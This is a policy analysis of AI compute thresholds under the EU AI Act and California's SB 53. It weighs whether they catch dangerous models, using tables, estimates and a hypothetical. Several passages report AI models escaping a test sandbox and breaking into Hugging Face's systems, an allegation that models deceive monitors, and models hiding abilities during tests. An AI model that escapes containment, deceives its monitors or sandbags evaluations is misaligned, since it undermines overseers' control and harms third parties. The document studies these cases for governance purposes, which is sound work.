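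Sacks said the leading models use 100 times the proposed threshold, or roughly 10^27 operations, which looks too high for at least some of them. Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is half that, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reproduces Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which is only 6.6 × 10^25. Four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken under 10^26 operations, less than ten times the proposed threshold. Kaplan also wrote that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, so forecasts that rely on such estimates may overstate how many models are above 10^26.

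The figure of 10^27 fits an older trend. Around 2024, Epoch AI calculated that if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the top models of 2026 would use over 1,000 times as much as a model trained with 10^24 operations, or more than 10^27.

Sacks's worry about startups still holds after the correction, because it depends on the cost of a 10^25 run, which many startups could now afford. A revenue test like California's would address most of the objection, but the European threshold doesn't include one.

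TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Crossing the compute threshold would apparently not be enough to keep a model off the market.

Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability largely avoids false alarms, since a harmless model gives few people grounds to sue. But it deters a developer only up to the amount the developer could pay, and an engineered epidemic could cost far more than that.

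### What a false alarm costs

Defenders of the thresholds can reply to all these critics that a false alarm costs less than a miss. Some arithmetic shows how far that reply goes. Let F be the cost of examining a harmless model, and B the net benefit of examining a dangerous one. A threshold is worth having when

precision × B > (1 − precision) × F

or, rearranged, when precision > F ÷ (F + B). If B is 100 times F, a precision of about 1% is enough. A single dangerous model among the 33 on Epoch's list would already make it 3%. But B counts only the harm that scrutiny prevents, which may be much less than the harm the model could do. If nobody acts on a developer's report, B is close to zero, and even light paperwork is wasted.

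F was small under the American reporting rule and is larger in Europe. Even answering the European regulator's questions takes work. Mätzler remarks that the AI Office's first inquiry, titled "Simple request for information", was less simple than its title suggests.

F also rises with the number of models, because regulators have limited staff. Hooker wrote in 2024 that governments were severely short of people with technical AI experience, and Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of models could strain the authorities that enforce these rules. If an office can examine only ten models closely in a year, a harmless model may take the place of a dangerous one, which the office then misses.

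Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models altogether. Lighter duties seem better while nobody can tell in advance which models are harmless, because excluding a model also ends the testing that might show it to be dangerous.

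## The view that the thresholds missed dangerous models

Other critics think the thresholds, especially the American one of 10^26, were too high, so regulators had no reason to look at some models that turned out to be dangerous. These critics gained an example in July 2026, when two OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's SB 53, which uses the 10^26 threshold, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

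### The case for a lower line

The threshold for a reporting rule should be low, because missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a safe one. A threshold as high as 10^26 operations could work only if developers kept improving their best models by using more training compute, but they could also improve them in other ways. If algorithms improve as fast as LawAI's article suggests, developers can now use far less compute to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2023. Anthropic has disclosed that some of its frontier models fell below the threshold, which suggests that the problem is not just theoretical.

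Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, a few weeks after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. They pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the 10^26 threshold. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government evaluator, had found those models far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Singer and Phillips-Robins added that better algorithms could put still more capable models below the threshold.

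The DeepSeek example is suggestive, but it concerns weak safeguards, which matter only if the model can do something harmful once they fail. A lower compute threshold also might not have brought DeepSeek fully under SB 53, since the law's revenue test might still exempt the company from most duties. From 2027, the law requires the California Department of Technology to write an annual report to inform whether the compute and revenue tests need updating, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened before that requirement began.

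### The break-in at Hugging Face

The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that August, describes a cybersecurity test OpenAI ran on two models, one already public and one unreleased, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Between 9 and 13 July they carried out 17,600 hacking actions and got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face judged that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, but the models exposed weaknesses much faster than any human.

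The known harm was modest. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intrusion reached five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. No public account seems to mention a death, an injury or a large financial loss.

Companies have reported other incidents like it. Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and Meta disclosed something similar. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleged that the company had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of losing control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single out one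 company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The break-in is enough to count both OpenAI models as dangerous. Whether the 10^26 threshold caught them depends on their training compute, which does not seem to be public for either model.

### Why SB 53 did not apply

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's explanation that the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". This almost certainly refers to how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, not to the compute threshold of 10^26.

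That bar is high. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, a developer must report an incident that causes death or bodily injury, one in which a catastrophic risk materializes, or deceptive behaviour by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, and AI activity that escapes its developer's control. The break-in fits both descriptions well. But the definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and access to five datasets falls far short of either threshold.

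Somebody might have argued that the July incident was reportable under the category of deception. In his complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", but this charge is about its models in general. The state would have had to show that the two models in the July incident deceived OpenAI and that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The statute also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. A hacking test arguably isn't such an evaluation, but OpenAI could have disputed that.

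Singer and Phillips-Robins noticed the problem in 2025, writing that the bar was significantly higher than in earlier drafts of SB 53 or in New York's RAISE Act as then proposed, and that governments might learn less from incidents as a result. To meet opponents' objections, the legislature had also removed the bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

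The role of compute is easier to see with the reporting rule written out. OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, so two conditions remain:

duty to report = (model above 10^26) AND (incident in a listed category)

The law required a report only if both conditions were met, and the second was not, at least in the state's view. If the two models took more than 10^26 operations, they crossed the compute threshold, but the law still required no report. If they took less, they met neither condition, and lowering the threshold would have removed only one of the two obstacles.

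It is hard to say which of these is true. In October 2025 Singer and Phillips-Robins cited outside estimates that recent OpenAI models were among the few above 10^26, but Epoch AI's estimate puts GPT-5 below that threshold. The models of July 2026 were newer, but they did not necessarily use more training compute.

Internal testing explains at most part of the gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) connects the two, reporting that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training after an incident that triggered no disclosure rule. One of the two models was already public, so a rule that applied only to released models could have covered at least that one. SB 53 also already requires a large developer to explain, in its published safety framework, how it assesses and reduces risks before it uses a frontier model extensively inside the company,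 including the risk that the model gets around internal oversight. The law seems to lack a clear duty to monitor a model during training and testing, before it is used extensively.

| Condition | What SB 53 requires | The OpenAI case | Would changing this alone have made the hack reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | No public figure | No |
| Seriousness of the incident | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | Five customer datasets accessed | Yes, if the models were above 10^26 |
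| Stage of development | Safety frameworks cover extensive internal use; no clear duty to monitor tests | One public model and one unreleased model, both under test | No |

The compute threshold could still have mattered indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services periodic assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use, including cases in which a frontier model circumvents oversight. OpenAI may therefore have eventually owed California some account of the two models' behaviour, even without an incident report, but only if the models were above 10^26. The law's requirement for a safety framework also depended on that threshold, though OpenAI already had its own safety rules before the break-in and they did not prevent it.

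OpenAI's leading models are very probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, yet the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The comparison with California is imperfect, because the Commission could not yet enforce its rules and the AI Act's exclusion for research models may apply. But it suggests that a lower threshold alone would not have led to a report to California.

Bonta's choice of laws fits this reading but doesn't prove it. He sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance provisions, and as Xinhua describes the claims, neither depends on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so an attorney general who saw a clear breach of SB 53 would probably have sued under it.

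### What Wiener and OpenAI want changed

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing the earlier bill, SB 1047, and signing a narrower one. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, submit to annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut them down promptly. These duties are much heavier than SB 53's, and an outside auditor might have spotted a weak test environment. The shutdown requirement would have helped less, because someone has to notice that a model is loose before shutting it down, and Hugging Face took days to detect the intrusion.

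SB 1047 also set its initial compute threshold at 10^26 operations and further required a training cost of more than $100 million, so signing it would not have brought any smaller model under the law. Wiener has a good case that California required too little of the developers it covered, but that doesn't show that it covered too few models.

OpenAI's request, which its global affairs team published on 21 August, is also about duties. The company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but it now wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents. It defines these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would meet this definition, which doesn't require deaths or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements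 throughout development.

As reported, OpenAI's request would leave the 10^26 threshold unchanged. OpenAI knows how much compute its two models took. If they were below the threshold, its proposed amendment would not cover them, because it applies to "frontier models", unless California also changed the definition of that term. This weakly suggests that the models were above 10^26, but a company might also propose a rule that it expects to affect its rivals more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive who doubts that competitors could absorb the cost as easily as OpenAI can. OpenAI says its new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

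### California's review and the 10^26 line

On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols, and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. The Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, two months later, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson.

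Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said that the review blames reliance on the 10^26 line for the law's failure to cover the break-in. If so, that would be the best official support for the view that the line was too high. But the list of recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) does not mention a compute line. It calls for:

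- baseline standards, set by the state, for all AI companies
- independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment
- wider reporting of safety incidents
- containment plans that developers have had verified, with power for the state to order an emergency shutdown
- power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input

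Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes the same proposals, again with no new compute threshold.

Baseline standards for every AI company would apply below 10^26, so McCandlish's reading fits the first recommendation. The other recommendations fit different diagnoses equally well. Testing throughout training would address the gap for models that developers haven't yet released, and wider incident reporting would address the gap that the state itself gave as its reason. The list is too broad to show which fault its authors thought decisive. McCandlish's employer also has its own proposal for a lower threshold, which is a reason to check the review's exact words before relying on a summary.

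Outside researchers give the reporting rules more attention. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53 with Singer as lead writer, argues that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also counts the choice of which companies the law should cover among the early decisions that will shape the system for years.

The present definitions could remain in force through 2027. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027, but Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass with an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.

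### Anthropic's proposal to start at 10^25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that the law cover large developers' models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Limiting the rule to large developers partly answers David Sacks's objection that such a low threshold would burden startups. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026, the change would roughly triple the number of models above the threshold, before excluding those from smaller developers.

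That drawback seems acceptable for a law whose main purpose is to collect information. The change would protect against the possibility that the two OpenAI models were below 10^26 operations, and the more likely possibility that some future dangerous model will be. However, it would not have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable under SB 53's current definition of an incident, so California would have to change that definition too.

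Each change depends on the other. If California adopted OpenAI's definition of a serious incident but kept the 10^26 line, training compute would determine whether a small break-in had to be reported. Anthropic's three incidents involved unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, so they would probably meet the new definition, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If the models in those incidents were below that line, Anthropic would still have had no duty to report. That would be a failure of the compute line, which the OpenAI case, on present evidence, is not.

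## The view that compute was the wrong thing to measure

Some critics think the thresholds are too low, and others think they are too high. A third group thinks no threshold would have worked, because training compute leaves out too much of what makes a model dangerous. Some in this group would regulate models according to what they can do, while others would regulate the companies that make them.

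Governor Newsom was a prominent early supporter of this view. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computations or on its actual risks, Transformer reported. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett (2025) asked experts about 98 statements. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but were divided over what role training compute should play.

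### Why no number would do

No compute threshold can separate a dangerous model from a harmless one trained with the same amount of compute. A regulator can tolerate a few such pairs, but if there are many, changing the threshold won't help much.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, accept that the law uses rough proxies all the time, but think training compute is becoming a worse one. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, and they think it unlikely that o3-mini took 10^26 operations to train.

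They also argue that some of the danger lies outside any single model, so a model's training compute doesn't measure it. A developer could run dozens of small models together as one system, which isn't necessarily safer than one large model just because each part took less compute. A capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge could work with a weaker model that has some. Or a foreign government could steal an algorithm and use it to build powerful models of its own.

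Training compute also gets harder to count. If a model keeps learning after release, it is unclear whether the computation it performs for users counts as training. If a model above the threshold invents a better architecture, somebody has to decide whether a small model built on that architecture also counts as above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer such questions, but different states might answer them differently, and developers would favour whichever method kept them below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly warns that rules that exclude repeated computations and discarded branches of training could hide substantial parts of a model's development.

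Ball's earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, compared the thresholds to the standard units that postrevolutionary France imposed to replace a confusing mix of local measures. Governments like simple measures because they make a complicated activity easier to administer. The comparison is only partly a criticism, since the kilogram proved quite useful.

These are reasons to expect that compute will sort models badly, and they don't show how badly it has done so. But they are enough to make the alternatives worth comparing on a concrete case. Suppose a model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, half the European threshold, and can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the training run would cost about $3.5 million. Now suppose that either of two laboratories might have made it:

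- The large laboratory has $5 billion in annual revenue, spends $3 billion a year on AI research and development, and has also trained a model above 10^26.
- The small laboratory has $20 million in revenue, spends $40 million, and lets anyone download the model.

Both compute thresholds miss the model in either case, although the European Commission could still designate it.

### Rules based on what a model can do

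In June 2026 Joshua Achiam criticized AI safety advocates for pursuing FLOP limits instead of technical standards for releasing models. Achiam has worked on safety research at OpenAI and is now its chief futurist, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). The kind of standard he wanted might, for example, forbid releasing a model that can write working cyberattacks until its safeguards have withstood a specified set of attempts to break them.

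Achiam was right that such standards are missing. Moses observed in November 2026 that California has no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. At the federal level, ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* finds no law or proposal that requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Yet ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria.

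FLOP limits are less clearly to blame. A law can contain both a threshold, which determines which developers have duties, and a standard, which determines what they must do. SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a duty to plan tests and reduce the risk of critical harms. Developers would have written those plans themselves, so they would fall short of a common technical standard, but the duty shows that advocates wanted more than a compute threshold. Shavit also replies that compute limits protect smaller models from regulation.

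The capability thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks come closest to Achiam's alternative. A developer describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the first model to reach that level. The definition of "Critical" doesn't mention compute, so it would fit our hypothetical model whichever laboratory trained it.

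California has already put this idea into a law based on compute. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended SB 53 to require only developers above the compute threshold to state their capability thresholds, disclose when a model exceeds one, and document what they did about it.

A weakness of letting companies write the thresholds is that they can also change them. ARI claims that in the past two years all three leading developers have weakened their safety promises or found ways around them. But changes aren't always for the worse. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's revision came with new monitoring that adds about 20% compute overhead.

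A government could write the thresholds instead. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by the abilities relevant to the risks, and keep the definition up to date. OpenAI now supports something similar. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation, though a company that already tests its models' capabilities could comply more easily than most of its smaller rivals.

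### Finding out what a model can do

Rules based on capabilities apply late, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra was at that level.

That was early enough for a decision about release. It would be too late for rules about security during training, and a release standard would not have applied to the unreleased model that helped break into Hugging Face in July. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge mostly in training, when they are hardest to measure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning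 run. This would move some of the assessment into training, but somebody would still have to define which runs count as "frontier".

A rule based on dangerous abilities also gives developers a reason not to look for them, because finding one brings expensive duties. The cheapest policy is then to test badly and disclose little. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public depends on large developers for most of what it knows about the newest models. A government could require tests whatever the developer expects to find, but it would then need another rule to decide who must test, which is what training compute was supposed to provide.

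Even a test run in good faith can give the wrong answer, because a model that recognises the test could hide an ability or behave better than in ordinary use. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention preliminary experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid losing their original goals in training, though researchers dispute how well this predicts behaviour elsewhere. Training compute has an advantage here because a model can't change it by behaving differently during a test.

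Results also depend on how hard the evaluators try. An evaluator who gives a model few tools, little time or few attempts may conclude that it can't do something a determined attacker could make it do. Thorough work is expensive. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, with credits that OpenAI paid for. That was an incident investigation, not a capability test, but few small laboratories could afford anything on that scale, and an evaluator that relies on a developer's credits isn't fully independent.

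For our hypothetical model, the chance that a capability rule works is roughly

chance of a serious test × chance that the test reveals the ability

Suppose a capability rule covers both laboratories. The large one always tests its models, and its tests detect a dangerous model 80% of the time. The small one has a 20% chance of running a serious test, and that test has a 40% chance of detecting a dangerous model. The rule then has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous model at the large laboratory and only an 8% chance at the small one. These figures are invented, but the difference is probably realistic.

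### Rules based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers directly. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and suggest that legislators could count only compute spending.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are much more like banks than like drug manufacturers. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't change after it ships. Banks change their products constantly, and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, so many bank rules depend on features of the institution, such as its size. The list of leading AI companies also changes more slowly than the list of leading models, so a company-based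 test would need updating less often.

Under this approach, nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The company could report regularly on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in whatever it is training, storing or running, and report major decisions in between. The duties could also cover the theft of algorithms and sabotage by employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't say how strict the duties should be, but they mention options ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

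In our example, this rule catches the large laboratory's model even though it was cheap to train, and misses the small laboratory's identical one.

Existing laws use company tests for nearly the opposite purpose. SB 53 applies a revenue test in addition to its compute threshold. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, the revenue test covers the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates. Because developers must meet both conditions, the revenue test can only shrink the set of regulated developers, and it does nothing to catch a model that a large laboratory trains with little compute.

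a16z's *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds* proposes replacing tests of compute or development cost with a revenue test, because a small company can build an expensive model. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in such companies, so it has a stake in the outcome. A revenue test would catch the large laboratory in our example, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would also catch a rich newcomer with no revenue.

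They also describe a compromise that keeps the compute threshold. A law could regulate all the risky activities of any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. The large laboratory meets that condition, so the law would also cover its cheap model. This seems the easiest repair to SB 53, and it weakens the claim that no number of operations could have worked, because a compute threshold may be a reasonably good way to select companies even if it is a bad way to select models.

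| Rule | The model from the large laboratory | The same model from the small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10^25 | Misses it, unless the Commission designates it | Misses it, unless the Commission designates it |
| SB 53's compute and revenue tests | Miss it | Miss it |
| Capability rule | Catches it if the tests are good enough | Applies, but probably fails for lack of serious testing |
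| $1 billion in research spending | Catches it | Misses it |
| All activities of any developer with one model above 10^26 | Catches it | Misses it |

### Small developers and open releases

A company might try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan aren't very worried about this, because courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

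They take the problem of small laboratories more seriously. If many developers behind the frontier can build models that help with biological weapons, regulating the largest companies won't be enough. They admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with help from frontier models.

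Open release makes this worse. Once the small laboratory has published its model, people can run copies that no company controls, so any rule has to take effect before publication. A capability rule could do that if somebody tested the model in time, but a spending threshold would never apply to the model.

A company test could still give early warning if dangerous abilities usually appear first at large developers, even when the first model with such an ability took little compute to train.

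Company-based regulation has some support in Washington. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization for AI whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Its designers would still have to define which companies count as frontier developers.

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, leaves that choice open in its summary. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, it treats the question as one of which companies the rules should cover, but the summary doesn't recommend replacing the 10^26 line with a spending test or a capability test. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, was on the report's advisory group. The summary presents SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. This makes the choice of companies more important, because California will learn much less about any developer the law leaves out.

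## Which models were found dangerous, and how much training compute they used

Testing the thresholds requires a list of dangerous models and a compute figure for each, and both are incomplete. Developers and governments have published findings of danger for only a handful of models, and most of those models come from companies that keep their training compute secret. The evidence is enough to judge roughly how well the European threshold of 10^25 worked, but not to answer most questions about the American threshold of 10^26.

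### Three marks of danger

A model belongs on the list if its developer applied safeguards that the developer's own rules reserve for more dangerous models, if a government evaluator found a serious capability, or if somebody documented an incident. The list mainly covers biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and leaves out other harms, such as those a chatbot might cause to a distressed user.

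A developer's safeguards are the weakest evidence, because a developer can switch them on as a precaution. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal rules on dangerous abilities, the company must strengthen its safeguards in either of two cases:

stronger safeguards required = (the model has reached a capability threshold) OR (Anthropic has not yet determined that it is far enough below)

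A model may therefore have stronger safeguards because it is dangerous, or only because nobody has ruled out that it is. This matters a good deal for the count, since the four earliest models on the list all received stronger safeguards as a precaution.

### Biological weapons: the precautions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which none of its earlier models had needed. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. It had expected that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might need them, but concluded that it did not.

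The new measures on use concern only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate models called classifiers screen requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. More than 100 security controls protect the model's parameters from theft. Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4 needed the level of protection above ASL-3, and said it might remove the ASL-3 measures if further tests showed the model didn't need them. It doesn't seem to have removed them, and later that year it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 at the same level.

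OpenAI took a similar step within two months. In its framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user, as High. On 7 August it did the same for the reasoning model in GPT-5. In the system card (safety document) for each release, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

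Government evaluators have said less about particular models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It did not name the models, so nobody can match the finding to a compute figure.

### Hacking: from documented misuse to a "Critical" rating

The evidence on hacking began with an incident in August 2025, when Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic's accounts focus on the tool rather than a particular model. Epoch AI puts the two main Claude models of that summer, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, at 5.0 × 10^25 and 1.5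 × 10^26 operations, and grades both figures as speculative. Whichever model the attackers used was therefore probably above the European threshold, but the American threshold falls between the two estimates.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. It called this a precaution too.

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is a much stronger case because it has two of the three marks. Anthropic held it back from general release after it had found thousands of serious software flaws, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems. The UK AI Security Institute then tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies more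 to weakly protected organisations than to well-guarded ones.

Mythos Preview's successors are probably at least as good at hacking. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of data that Anthropic published in December, gives Mythos Preview and June's Fable 5 the same pretraining loss, 0.250. On Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, Fable 5 scored 169.9 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. But the list includes only Mythos Preview, because general ability isn't one of the three marks.

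The last three entries on the list are OpenAI models. Two of them broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The third is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity that September after tests. One of the July models was still unreleased and could have been an early version of Astra, in which case the list counts one model twice.

### Open-weight models from China

Leading Chinese models are the most important test of the European threshold, because several of them were trained with fewer than 10^25 operations and anyone can download them. None clearly has any of the three marks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three DeepSeek models in 2025 and found that they had weak safeguards but lagged behind American models at cybersecurity tasks.

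The closest thing to a finding of danger comes from Epoch AI, a private research group. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which the group's researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, the published fixes for security flaws in Firefox. Developers publish these fixes before most users install them, and an attacker can work backwards from a fix to the flaw. In an offline test environment, GLM 5.3 did this without human input for six recent versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. It built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker.

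The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, but the ability to attack another browser with more than 200 million users is still serious. GLM 5.3 is missing from the list only because Epoch AI is neither a government nor the model's developer, which seems a rather arbitrary reason to exclude it. It makes sense to count the dangerous models both with and without GLM 5.3.

### What Chinese developers disclose about compute

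Chinese developers often publish the size of their models and the amount of training data, so outsiders can work out the total. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the active parameters gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

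The total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations is plausible given DeepSeek's hardware figures. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining on Nvidia's H800, which can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, so the total implies that they ran at about 35% of their peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, and the share would be lower if measured against the chip's 8-bit peak.

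Later training added little to V3's compute. DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1 with about 147,000 more chip-hours, roughly 5% of V3's total. For V3.1, one of the models the American government tested, DeepSeek trained V3 on another 840 billion tokens, which added about 0.2 × 10^24 operations.

The same formula works for other Chinese open-weight models:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pretraining compute |
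|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |

There seems to be no public training-compute figure for GLM 5.3. If its developer built it on GLM-5, further training would have needed nearly half as much compute as GLM-5's pretraining to take it over the European threshold. The threshold may therefore have missed GLM 5.3, though it may have caught it if the model is larger and was trained from scratch.

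### Estimates for closed models

Much less information is available about closed models, so estimates of their training compute can be imprecise. For GPT-4o, one of the best-known models of 2024, Epoch AI puts the 10th percentile at 10^25 FLOP and the 90th at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. By this estimate, there is about a 10% chance that GPT-4o was below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Estimates from benchmark scores are the least reliable. Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute was known. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Qwen-2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, and this error put the model on the wrong side of the European threshold. For DeepSeek-V2 the estimate was 4.6 times too high. The method assumes that a developer gets a typical amount of capability from each operation, so it tends to overestimate the compute used by unusually efficient developers.

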